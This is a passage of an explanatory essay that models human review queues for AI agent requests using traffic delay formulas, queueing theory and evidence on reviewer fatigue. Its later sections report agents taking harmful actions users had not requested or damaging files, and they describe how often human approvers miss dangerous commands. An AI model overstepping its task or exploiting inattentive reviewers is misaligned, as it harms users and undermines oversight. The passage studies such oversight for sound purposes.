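Akçelik's function assumes no queue at the start of the period and no peak in demand during it, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. A team that begins the day with a backlog would have to add the time needed to clear it.

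Copying a version of Akçelik's formula meant for roads can also introduce an error. Bay Area Metro's *Volume Delay Functions (VDFs) in TM2PY*, which documents a traffic model for the San Francisco region, fixes T at one hour. With a load ratio of 1.5 and the reviewers' other values, this version gives a wait of about 17 minutes, but the correct wait for an eight-hour overload is about two hours.

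### The Los Angeles study

Dowling and Skabardonis compared these formulas with traffic data in *Urban Arterial Speed–Flow Equations for Travel Demand Models*. The regional planning agency for Southern California wanted to better predict average speeds on city streets with traffic signals. The researchers counted vehicles at intersections and measured speeds with GPS-equipped cars. According to a National Academies conference summary, the sample was 216 hourly observations on 54 directional street segments at eight sites, plus 45 observations on the I-10 freeway.

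The researchers considered seven types of formula. They rejected linear and polynomial formulas because these reach zero speed at high load, which could make the assignment program divide by zero. They also rejected logarithmic and power formulas, which have no usable value on an empty road. They fitted the remaining three, an exponential curve, the BPR curve and Akçelik's function, to the observations below capacity.

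With a free-flow speed of 40 miles an hour, the standard BPR curve overestimated speeds by an average of 11.5 miles an hour. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses more weight, was 16 miles an hour. Fitting the curve to the data reduced the average error to 0.3 miles an hour and the root-mean-square error to 9.8. The exponential curve also had a root-mean-square error of 9.8, and Akçelik's function had 9.4.

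Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting, and the choice among fitted formulas made little difference. The fitted BPR parameters were about 2.25 and 1.58, so travel time at capacity was 3.2 times the free-flow time, compared with 1.15 times under the standard parameters.

Even the best curve left large errors, because the load ratio explained only about 30 percent of the variation in speed. The timing of signals at successive intersections also affected speed. Dowling and Skabardonis remark that the data points were scattered widely enough for almost any speed–flow curve to pass through them. A close fit below capacity was therefore weak evidence for any particular formula.

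The study had no field data above capacity because the researchers excluded observations in which the traffic counts missed waiting vehicles. They instead compared each formula with the delay that queueing theory predicts when vehicles wait their turn at an intersection. This delay was zero up to capacity and then rose in a straight line, as in the fluid queue.

Between one and two times capacity, the standard BPR, fitted BPR and exponential curves all underestimated the theoretical delay. The BPR curve eventually rose above the queue line. Only Akçelik's function agreed with the theory, which was nearly inevitable because he derived it from the same theory. The comparison shows that the BPR curve does not behave like a queue above capacity, but not how accurately either one predicts observed delays there.

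The fitted curve would still underestimate the delay for the ten reviewers. At a load ratio of 1.5, parameters of 2.25 and 1.58 would add about 26 minutes to a six-minute review. That is more than the standard curve's 4.6 minutes but less than the two-hour wait in an eight-hour overload.

Simulations can supply the missing cases above capacity, and their results for Akçelik's function are mixed. In tests reported by the U.S. Department of Transportation, it reproduced speeds on a simulated stretch of the I-880 freeway better than the standard BPR curve when demand exceeded capacity. But on Ventura Boulevard, an arterial street in Los Angeles, it tended to overestimate delay when demand was between 70 and 170 percent of capacity.

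### Studies that favour a refitted curve

Other road studies have found that a BPR curve with new parameters can outperform Akçelik's function. On Florida's freeways and toll roads, Moses and colleagues found that refitted versions of the BPR curve and Davidson's older queue-based formula matched observed speeds more closely than Akçelik's function or the conical function, another alternative to the BPR curve. The refitted BPR values for urban freeways were 0.263 and 6.869. *Calibrating Volume Delay Functions for Urban Roads in Delhi, India* (2025) compared the same types of curve against crowd-sourced traffic data and video recordings. A calibrated BPR curve performed best, particularly at high load ratios.

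These results show that the BPR formula can fit congested traffic in some cases. But the Florida detectors, like the Los Angeles ones, could not count demand above capacity. Moses and colleagues calculated that demand with a formula based on the flow, speed and spacing of vehicles at capacity, so the fit depends partly on their formula.

A refitted curve's parameters can also include the effect of an overload's usual length. If a road is congested for about an hour every weekday morning, a curve fitted to those mornings will include the effect of an hour's queue, even though it has no term for time. It would then be wrong on a day when congestion lasted three hours. A curve fitted to a review team's logs would have the same problem if the team's overloads varied in length.

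### Spiess's conical function

According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, Spiess objected to how the BPR curve behaves in traffic assignment programs. When the ratio of volume to capacity is high, a small change in volume changes travel time a lot, but when the ratio is low, even a large change has almost no effect. For the ten reviewers, a ten percent rise in demand from 200 requests an hour to 220 raises the BPR forecast from 20.4 minutes to 27.1, while a ten percent rise from 50 to 55 adds less than two seconds. Spiess also objected that high powers take longer to compute.

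Spiess proposed the conical delay function instead:

t = t0 × [2 + √(α²(1 − x)² + β²) − α(1 − x) − β]

where α is an adjustable value greater than one and β = (2α − 1)/(2α − 2). The function gives t0 on an empty road and twice t0 at capacity. Far above capacity it approaches a straight line, so it avoids the BPR curve's extreme sensitivity to volume.

A straight line is also what the fluid queue calls for, but its slope has to be right. With α = 4, the conical function gives the ten reviewers a latency of 18 minutes at a load ratio of 1.2, 31 minutes at 1.5 and 54 minutes at 2. The slope far above capacity is 2αt0, while the slope of the fluid queue's average wait is T/2. The two are equal when

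α = T/(4t0)

For an eight-hour shift and six-minute reviews, α has to be 20 for the conical function to match the fluid queue. It then gives latencies of 55, 126 and 246 minutes, almost exactly the same as the queue's. For a four-hour overload, α would have to be 10. The function can therefore match a queue above capacity only if the forecaster changes α whenever the length of the overload changes. At capacity, it would still give twice the uncongested latency for any α, however unevenly requests arrived.

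### Static models and the order of arrival

Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan make a broader criticism of both the BPR and conical functions. Both belong to static models, which assume that conditions stay the same throughout the period. Boyles and colleagues explain that with such a function, each additional vehicle slows every other vehicle on the road, including those ahead of it, but real drivers respond almost entirely to the traffic in front of them.

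Review queues have the same one-way dependence when reviewers take requests in order. A request that arrives at 4 p.m. cannot delay one that a reviewer decided at 10 a.m. But if a forecaster puts the whole day's demand into the BPR curve, the afternoon's requests raise the latency forecast for the morning's.

Early researchers in dynamic traffic modelling tried to improve on the curve by dividing the day into shorter periods and applying versions of it to each one, with methods for linking trips that spanned several periods. Boyles and colleagues report that the field has largely abandoned this approach because it captures changes in demand but leaves the other faults of these functions in place. For example, the functions cannot represent a queue that fills a road and blocks the roads behind it, because each one depends only on its own road's volume.

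Dynamic models, which follow vehicles through time, need demand data for each part of the day and accurate capacities, and one wrong capacity can distort results across a whole network. A single review queue avoids most of these problems. A forecaster can model it hour by hour as a fluid queue in a spreadsheet, using the arrivals in each hour, the team's capacity and the starting backlog.

### The case for the curve in route planning

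The strongest defence of the BPR curve is that it suits its original purpose, finding route equilibria. Boyles and colleagues note that static models with such functions have an equilibrium, which is unique under mild conditions, whereas a dynamic model may have several or none. They add that a computer can find the static equilibrium within minutes, even for a large network. They recommend static models when the inputs are very uncertain, as in forecasts decades ahead, or when planners need to compare many scenarios.

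The curve can also be judged by the traffic volumes a model predicts with it, rather than by its travel times. Moses and colleagues did this for the Orlando region. For freeways between eight and nine in the morning, the typical error in predicted volume was 11.8 percent with the refitted BPR curve, 28.4 percent with Akçelik's function and 31.5 percent with the standard BPR curve. On toll roads in the same hour, the refitted curve had the largest error of the three, 57.9 percent. It had the best results overall, but few permanent counting stations were available in the region to check the predictions.

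Ease of computation is not a reason to prefer the BPR curve to Akçelik's function, which also increases smoothly and stays finite. The U.S. Department of Transportation cites work by Dowling in which models using Akçelik's function reached equilibrium in fewer iterations, because the function is nearly straight at high load ratios.

Bay Area Metro's San Francisco model uses a modified BPR curve for freeways and Akçelik's function for arterials and local roads, where much of the delay occurs at intersections. A review queue is closer to the second case, since requests wait at one point for a reviewer to become free.

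## How the pattern of agent requests changes the delay

The fluid queue in the eight-hour example received a constant 150 requests an hour. Real demand usually rises and then falls, and some agents stop sending requests while they wait for an answer. Both patterns change how delay grows with load, and one kind of burst produces the fourth power in the BPR curve.

### A burst that rises and falls

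Suppose requests reach 100 an hour, the ten reviewers' capacity, at nine o'clock. They climb to 130 an hour at ten, fall back to 100 at eleven and keep falling, so the arrival rate follows a parabola. Newell, a traffic researcher, analysed queues of this kind from 1968 onward. *Estimating key traffic state parameters through parsimonious spatial queue models* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended his method to other arrival patterns.

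At t hours after nine o'clock, demand exceeds capacity by

γ × t × (T − t)

where T is the length of the overload, here two hours, and γ measures how sharply arrivals peak. The excess is 30 requests an hour at t = 1, so γ is 30 requests per hour cubed. Adding up the excess since nine o'clock gives the backlog:

backlog = γ(T·t²/2 − t³/3)

The backlog peaks at 40 requests at eleven, when arrivals fall back to capacity. Over the next hour, 60 requests arrive and the reviewers decide 100, so the backlog returns to zero at noon, when t is 1.5 times T.

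A two-hour overload therefore causes three hours of congestion. Let D be the total demand in the congested period and μ the capacity per hour. The reviewers are busy throughout, and the queue is empty when the period starts and ends, so they decide D requests at a rate of μ an hour. The congestion lasts D/μ hours, in this case 300/100 = 3 hours.

The area under the backlog curve is the total time that requests spend waiting, and it comes to γ(D/μ)⁴/36. Dividing by the D requests gives Newell's result:

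average delay = γ/(36μ) × (D/μ)³

For the ten reviewers, this is 30/3,600 × 27 = 0.225 hours, or 13.5 minutes. The request that arrives at eleven has the longest wait, 24 minutes.

The parabola suits only mild overloads, because the arrival rate has to keep falling until the queue clears. By then, the rate is three times as far below capacity as it was above capacity at the peak. In the example, it has dropped to 10 requests an hour. If the peak had been 150, the rate would have to fall to minus 50. Newell warned about negative arrival rates, which a parabola produces whenever the peak is more than a third above capacity.

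### The fourth power

Cheng and colleagues replace the parabola with a cubic curve, which can describe bursts that build up and die away at different speeds. They add a parameter m, the fraction of the congested period that has passed when the backlog is at its largest. For a parabola, m is always two-thirds. In the simplest cubic case m is one-half, and arrivals fall as far below capacity as they had risen above it. The rate then stays positive for any peak up to twice capacity, and

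average delay = γ/(120μ) × (D/μ)⁴

Here γ has a different unit, requests per hour to the fourth power. For other values of m, only the factor 1/120 changes.

This relationship has the same exponent as the BPR curve, and Cheng and colleagues propose it as a queueing-theory interpretation of the curve. The BPR exponent is then one more than the order of the polynomial that describes arrivals. The other BPR parameter, usually 0.15, depends on the sharpness and shape of the burst, the capacity and the free-flow time, which here is the unloaded review time. The parameter falls as the unloaded review time rises, so the delay does not depend on that time. This corrects a fault of the standard curve, which makes delay proportional to the unloaded review time.

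But they raise a duration to the fourth power, while the BPR curve uses a ratio. As Cheng and colleagues point out, D is the demand over the whole congested period, while the BPR volume is a rate per unit of time. Dividing the 300 requests by three hours gives an average demand of 100 an hour, so the load ratio over the congested period is exactly 1. It would be 1 for any burst that starts and ends with an empty queue, however long the wait, and the BPR curve would give 6.9 minutes every time. The two quantities are equal only if a forecaster counts all 300 requests as the demand of a single hour.

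### When the power law holds

The third and fourth powers also hold only if γ and the shape of the burst stay the same as the duration changes. The table compares the four arrival patterns that Cheng and colleagues analysed. Its last column shows each pattern applied to the ten reviewers, with a peak of 130 requests an hour and three hours of congestion.

| Arrival rate | Power of D/μ | Effect of doubling the duration, with γ or its equivalent fixed | Average wait in the example |
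|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 130, then steady at 70 | 1 | 2 times the wait | 13.5 min |
| Falls in a straight line from 130 to 70 | 2 | 4 times | 9 min |
| Parabola | 3 | 8 times | 13.5 min |
| Cubic, with m = 1/2 | 4 | 16 times | 9.4 min |

With γ fixed, a longer burst also has a higher peak. A parabolic burst with the same γ that causes only an hour and a half of congestion peaks at 107.5 requests an hour, and its average wait is 1.7 minutes. Doubling the duration multiplies the peak excess by four, from 7.5 to 30 requests an hour, and the average wait by eight. In the cubic case, it multiplies the peak excess by eight. If the peak stays at 130 requests an hour instead, doubling the duration only doubles the average wait, whichever pattern arrivals follow.

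There is no obvious reason for γ to stay constant when an organisation adds agents. The arrival rate is more likely to rise by the same percentage at every hour. Suppose arrivals follow a parabola that peaks at 110 an hour and cause three hours of congestion. The average wait is then 4.5 minutes. With 20 percent more agents, the peak rises to 132 an hour, the congestion lasts 4.9 hours and the average wait is 23.5 minutes, about five times as long. The standard BPR curve adds 1.3 minutes at the first peak rate and 2.7 minutes at the second.

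The duration in that example had to be calculated from the arrival rate and capacity, so Newell's formula cannot forecast delay from the load ratio alone. Someone who knows the arrival rate for each hour can compute the backlog without choosing a polynomial.

In a steady overload, D/μ is undefined because the congestion does not end and the average wait keeps growing. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, describes the result as an indefinitely long wait.

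Cheng and colleagues fitted the cubic pattern to data from a Los Angeles freeway, a Beijing ring road and taxi trips from Midtown Manhattan to Kennedy airport. It explained 90 to 94 percent of the variation in queue length or delay over the congested period. In Los Angeles, arrivals peaked only 6 percent above the rate at which vehicles left the bottleneck, yet congestion lasted more than six and a half hours. In Beijing, arrivals peaked 23 percent above the departure rate, and the researchers attribute the congestion to a sharp surge.

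The researchers chose γ and m to match the observed queues, so these fits show only that a cubic can describe a queue after it has happened. The researchers did not test whether delay rises with the fourth power of duration from one day to the next. The fits also give a reason to doubt that γ is constant, because relative to capacity it was about 200 times as large in Beijing as in Los Angeles.

In *Oversaturated intersections*, Doll, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) used video cameras to count arrivals and departures at traffic signals. They warn that arrivals become hard to measure when a queue reaches back to the previous intersection, because that intersection then limits how many vehicles can arrive. Review that blocks the agent has a similar effect, since an agent waiting for an answer sends no further requests.

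### Agents that stop for an answer

Suppose that N agents share the reviewers. Each one works for an average of Z hours, requests a review and stops until a human decides. A full cycle takes Z plus the review latency. Little's law, applied to the whole cycle, makes N equal to the number of decisions per hour times the length of the cycle. When the reviewers always have work waiting, they make decisions at capacity, so

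latency = N/capacity − Z

*The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models* (Denning and Buzen, 1978) derives this formula for computers that many people shared through terminals. There, a person thinks for a time Z, submits a job and waits for the machine. With AI agents the roles are reversed, and the machines wait for people. Models of this family worked well on the old systems, and one predicted response times on the University of Michigan's system to within 10 percent.

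If 200 agents each work for an hour between requests and the reviewers can decide 100 requests an hour, latency is 200/100 − 1 = 1 hour, including the review itself. With 400 agents, it is 3 hours.

The queue cannot grow without limit because each agent has at most one open request. It stops growing well before all the agents are in it, because agents send no new requests while they wait. With 200 agents, the queue settles at 100, since the other 100 agents send 100 requests an hour and the reviewers can decide that many. If 120 agents were waiting, the remaining 80 would send only 80 requests an hour and the queue would shrink.

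If all 200 agents start work at the same time with an empty queue, and their working periods vary randomly around one hour, the queue reaches about 63 percent of its final length after one hour and 95 percent after three. The formula therefore describes most of an eight-hour shift but overstates the delay in the first hours.

The formula also applies only when there are enough agents to keep the reviewers busy. *Bounds on Performance* places the crossover where the formula's result equals the unloaded response time. For the ten reviewers, this is 100 × (1 + 0.1) = 110 agents. With far fewer agents, latency stays close to six minutes. Near 110 it is somewhat higher, since requests sometimes coincide. A manager can also solve the formula for the number of agents a latency target allows. For a 15-minute target, this is at most about 100 × (1 + 0.25) = 125 agents.

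The next table compares agents that stop with agents that keep working and sending requests, again with Z equal to one hour. The fourth column is the average wait over an eight-hour shift in a fluid queue, assuming the reviewers stay until they have decided every request. For the BPR curve, demand is N/Z, the rate at which the agents would send requests if they never stopped.

| Agents | Latency if they stop | Share of agents idle | Average wait if they continue | BPR latency |
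|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 min | 1/3 | 2 h | 11 min |
| 200 | 1 h | 1/2 | 4 h | 20 min |
| 300 | 2 h | 2/3 | 8 h | 1 h 19 min |
| 400 | 3 h | 3/4 | 12 h | 3 h 56 min |

With blocking review, latency rises in a straight line, by 36 seconds for each extra agent. The BPR curve underestimates latency at 150, 200 and 300 agents and overestimates it at 400. It is right at about 360 agents, but that agreement depends on the values of Z and t0.

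A forecast based on the request log would be worse. Once the queue has settled, agents in every row of the table send 100 requests an hour, because they cannot send more. The measured load ratio is therefore 1, and the BPR forecast is 6.9 minutes whether there are 150 agents or 400. For blocking review, the number of agents and the time they work between requests are better inputs than the arrival count.

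The queue is shorter because agents stop working while they wait for review. In all four rows, only 100 agents are working at any moment. Going from 200 agents to 400 adds two hours to each review without increasing output. A task that needs five hours of agent work and five reviews takes five and a half hours when no other requests are in the queue, ten hours with 200 agents and 20 with 400. A stopped agent may use little computing power, but the person who assigned the task still has to wait.

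*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) compared closed and open versions of a web server, a shopping site's database and a simulated auction site. In the closed versions, a fixed number of users each waited for an answer before sending another request. In the open versions, requests arrived whether or not earlier ones had been answered. At the same high load, response times could be more than ten times as long in the open system. Uneven job lengths greatly lengthened waits in open systems but mattered much less in closed ones, where fewer short jobs can get stuck behind a long one. When job lengths varied widely, the two systems still differed even with 1,000 users, so a large number of agents does not by itself justify treating blocking review as an open queue.

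### When agents carry on or start other tasks

The limit on the backlog holds only if each agent has one open request at a time and the number of agents is fixed. If agents may continue working until they have five requests open, 200 agents can build up a backlog of 1,000, which takes the reviewers ten hours to clear. If agents never stop to wait for review, the backlog has no limit. An agent that continues also risks building on an action that the reviewer later rejects.

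Starting new agents has the same effect even if every agent stops for its own reviews. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a screen that lists a user's background sessions. A session waiting for permission appears under "Needs input", with the time it has waited, while the others keep running. Each new task the user types starts another session. If people start a new session whenever one stops, so that 200 are always working, those sessions send 200 requests an hour. The backlog then grows by 100 an hour, just as it would if the agents never stopped.

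Software can also start the sessions. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes orchestrators that turn a backlog, issue tracker or schedule into continuous work, and a person steps in only when something fails. The schedule determines how many sessions start, whether or not reviewers have finished reviewing the earlier ones.

Schroeder and colleagues call this mixture a partly open system, in which users arrive independently, make several requests in turn and leave. As a rule of thumb, they found that it behaves like an open system when users make five requests or fewer per visit, and like a closed one when they make ten or more. An agent that asks for permission dozens of times in a session would therefore behave like a closed system, and one that submits a single pull request would behave like an open one.

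The rule comes from tests below capacity, however, and can mislead in an overload. Suppose an orchestrator starts ten sessions an hour and each needs 12 reviews, one at a time. That is 120 reviews an hour for a team that can do 100. The queue grows by only one or two requests an hour, because each unfinished session has just one request open. After eight hours, about 13 extra sessions are unfinished, and together they still need about 160 reviews. The queue looks short, but the outstanding work has grown as much as it would in an ordinary overload. The time whole sessions take to finish is a better measure in this case.

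### Permission prompts, pull requests and audits

Permission prompts fit the blocking formula best, as long as the number of sessions is limited. Until 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval of every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away.

With such prompts, the reviewer is often the person who started the agents, and both Z and the review time are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic usage data quoted in the newsletter Latent Space. A turn isn't quite the same as the time between permission prompts, but it suggests the scale. If one person runs four sessions, each works for 45 seconds between prompts, and each prompt takes 30 seconds to check, latency is 4 × 30 − 45 = 75 seconds. On average, only 1.5 of the four sessions are working.

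Much of this blocking review is disappearing from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If Z in the example rose ninefold, from 45 seconds to nearly seven minutes, one person could handle about 14 sessions before a queue became inevitable.

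Pull requests usually fit the fluid queue better because the agent has finished its task and does not need to wait, though review can still delay it if its next task depends on the unmerged code. Claude Code's session screen lists pull requests separately, under "Ready for review". They are also becoming more common. Anthropic reports that users on its business plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests, although users who adopt it may differ from those who do not.

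Pull requests may also arrive in batches. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. If 50 engineers did the same and each review took six minutes, the ten reviewers would start the day with 150 requests. Clearing them would take an hour and a half, with an average wait of 45 minutes, even if nothing else arrived. The fluid queue can represent this jump as a starting backlog, but a smooth polynomial cannot describe it.

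In an after-the-fact audit, the agent does not wait for review because it has already acted. Anthropic audited sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. If people did the grading, a slow audit would not reduce the number of sessions that reached them, and an overload would build up as in the fluid queue. The organisation can still limit demand by auditing only a sample. The longer the audit takes, the longer a harmful action can go unnoticed, and the delay is harder to spot because no agents are sitting idle.

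Many teams will have a mix of these patterns, and the mix can change within months. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. A value of N that is accurate for today's shift may be far too low for forecasting next year's delays.

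## How reviewers' speed and accuracy change under load

The calculations so far assume that the ten reviewers decide 100 requests an hour however long the queue becomes, and that every decision is equally good. But even on a road, a queue can reduce the number of vehicles that get through. People under load may speed up, tire or read less carefully.

### When a queue lowers capacity

Transport economists call traffic "hypercongested" when it is so dense that adding vehicles reduces the flow. Small and Chu (2003), in *Hypercongestion*, describe this as a temporary response to a spike in demand. They show that on a straight highway with a bottleneck, delay follows the fluid queue, and the speed and spacing of vehicles inside the queue do not affect total trip times.

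However, the bottleneck's capacity can drop once a queue forms. Small and Chu cite measurements by Cassidy and Bertini in which it fell by 4 to 10 percent. The higher flow before the queue formed never lasted more than a few minutes, so Cassidy and Bertini recommend using the lower figure as the capacity.

A drop of this size matters most when demand is close to capacity. Suppose a long queue slows the ten reviewers from 100 decisions an hour to 95. At 150 requests an hour, the backlog after eight hours is about 440 requests instead of 400. At 105 an hour, it is about 80 instead of 40. At 97 an hour, the team can keep up until a busy spell creates a long queue, and then the backlog grows by two requests an hour.

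Fu, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the residual queue and queue-dependent capacity*, included such a drop in their model, which adds a queue term to the BPR curve, as described earlier. In their toy network, 1,200 vehicles an hour choose between two routes, one of which includes a link that can carry 600 an hour. In a conventional model without a capacity limit, 676 vehicles an hour use that link. In a model with a fixed capacity, 600 get through and 60 are in the queue after an hour. In Fu and colleagues' model, the queue lowers the link's capacity to 573, and 54 vehicles are left waiting.

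The queue is shorter despite the lower capacity because the number of drivers choosing that route falls from 660 to 627. If all 660 had still arrived, 87 would have been left waiting. Unlike these drivers, agents usually have no other queue to join.

In a dense street network, capacity can fall much further, because the queue at one intersection blocks traffic at others. In Small and Chu's simplest model of a city centre,

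outflow = 4μK(1 − K)

where μ is the largest possible outflow and K is the density of traffic as a fraction of the density at which it stops completely. Outflow peaks when K is one-half and falls to zero when K is one. If vehicles enter at 5 percent above the maximum outflow, the network jams after roughly 25 times the length of an uncongested trip. At 33 percent above, it jams after fewer than nine.

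Small and Chu write that the model suits any situation in which a backlog slows the processing of work. They compare it to a messy desk, where papers become harder to find as they pile up, and to officials who must answer extra inquiries when they fall behind. A review team could lose time in the same way. If people ask about a tenth of 400 open requests every hour and each answer takes three minutes, the reviewers lose 120 of their 600 minutes each hour. Their capacity drops to 80 requests an hour, and the backlog grows faster.

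### Hospital staff who speed up and tire

People can respond to a queue by working faster, which a stretch of road cannot do. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) measured this in two jobs at a US teaching hospital, one of which was moving patients around the building. Load was defined as the share of transporters who were busy. Across 17,000 trips, which averaged 13 minutes, a 20 percent rise in load made trips about 3 percent faster. But sustained load slowed them. Trips took about 0.9 percent longer when load had been 0.1 above the shift's average for four hours.

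For the other job, caring for heart and chest surgery patients, Kc and Terwiesch analysed 2,740 admissions. When load rose by 10 percent, stays were about 20 percent shorter, a difference of more than two days. But after a week in which load was one percentage point above average, stays were about six hours longer. A 10 percent increase in overwork was associated with a 2 percent increase in the likelihood of death, and the early discharges that came with high load were associated with a small increase in mortality.

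The surgical unit could shorten a stay by sending the patient home early, but a transporter still had to complete the trip. The transport figures are therefore better evidence of how much faster people can do the same work, and the gain was small. If reviewers responded the same way, a six-minute review would shorten to about 5.8 minutes as they went from 80 percent busy to fully busy. Capacity would rise from 100 requests an hour to 104, which would hardly help when 150 arrive.

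*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of a larger group of hospitals, reports an N-shaped relationship between occupancy and length of stay. Stays lengthen as a hospital fills, shorten as staff speed up, and lengthen again once staff can no longer compensate by working harder. Managers who count on the speedup to save money may see stays lengthen instead.

Load in Kc and Terwiesch's study is the share of transporters who are busy, so it cannot exceed 1. Their results show how people work when nearly everyone is busy, but not how they respond to a backlog of 400.

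### Less time for each case

Radiologists' work is closer to that of reviewers, because they search mostly normal images for occasional problems. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues found in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* that errors at a large US medical centre rose with the number of scans a specialist read per shift. The review article *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate increases the risk of overlooking something by 25 percent. At that rate, a radiologist who overlooked 8 percent of problems at the normal pace would overlook 10 percent at double the pace.

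According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, an article on how quickly radiologists should read bowel scans, fast reading may do little harm with a simple X-ray but commonly does harm with a CT scan made up of many images. Similarly, a reviewer can approve at a glance an agent's command to list the files in a folder, but not a command to run a long script.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports an average reading time of 16.3 minutes for scans with errors and 14.8 minutes for scans without. Difficult scans probably take longer and also cause more mistakes, so these hospital records do not prove that slower reading is safer. Patient Safety Solutions, a website on medical errors, describes a study that linked errors to unusually heavy caseloads but found no increase in errors towards the end of the day.

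Patent examination gives stronger evidence about review time, because the US Patent Office sets the hours for each application by rule. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, used records of more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted time by roughly 10 to 15 percent. For applications about artificial intelligence, examiners get 45.1 hours at the lowest pay grade they compared and 23.4 hours at the highest.

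Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with their own earlier records, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group. As examiners were promoted between those two grades and had less time per application, the share they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, compared with an average grant rate of 68 percent for all examiners. They also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare. Inventions patented in the US after these promotions were less likely to also win protection in Europe and Japan, which suggests that some of the extra patents were invalid.

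Time pressure made examiners more likely to approve applications because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a reason to reject it has to grant it. Permission prompts also make approval easier, since approving takes one click and rejecting requires the reviewer to find something wrong. A rule that denies any request nobody has reviewed in time would make refusal more likely.

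Promotion to the top grades also lets examiners sign off on their own decisions, which could have raised grant rates even if time had no effect. But grant rates also rose after promotions to lower grades, which did not change how examiners were supervised. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito applies the patent evidence to human review of AI output. The direction of the effect probably carries over, but its size may not, because a patent examiner has hours to decide and a person reading a permission prompt often takes seconds.

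### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of human approval with the classifier that checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a custom coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage because only the text had changed.

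The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 harmful commands they were shown, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed six that a tester had stopped.

Human testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. The drop may come from fatigue or habit, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start.

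Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own machines, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. This makes the catch rates hard to judge, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 percent.

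Data from real use suggest the same. In Anthropic's audit of flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These were not random samples of all sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have used it for different work.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the permission prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval also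 removes the wait, so the problem would not show up in a log of review latency.

### Experiments with permission decisions

Giving people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's instructions.

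One group had to review all 18 actions and approved 40.3 percent of the seven that went too far. In another group, a model approved eight actions and asked people about the other ten, including those seven. People in this group approved 46.1 percent of the seven, even though they received fewer prompts and spent an average of 12 seconds on each one instead of 8. A third group set rules in advance for kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, and when it asked about one of the seven, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time.

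Eighteen prompts are too few to test the decline that Anthropic reported after 50. Yan's results do show that people approve many unwanted actions even when they have few decisions to make.

What the prompt shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Some violations were visible only from earlier steps. In one scenario, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a report that it has filled with raw invoice data the user had told it not to share.

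The last column of the table converts the median decision time into a rough hourly rate for one reviewer. An actual capacity estimate would need the mean.

| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 221 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 154 |
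| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 93 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's overall effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 108 |

Replacing the short description with the summary raised the catch rate from 45 to 76 percent but roughly halved the number of decisions a reviewer could make in an hour. Reviewers took less time with the summary than with the log and appeared to approve fewer unsafe requests. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points fewer with the summary, but the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the summary may not have improved accuracy over the log. In real use, far fewer than half of requests are probably unsafe, and reviewers who rarely see a violation may be less alert than these volunteers.

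### What a high approval rate can show

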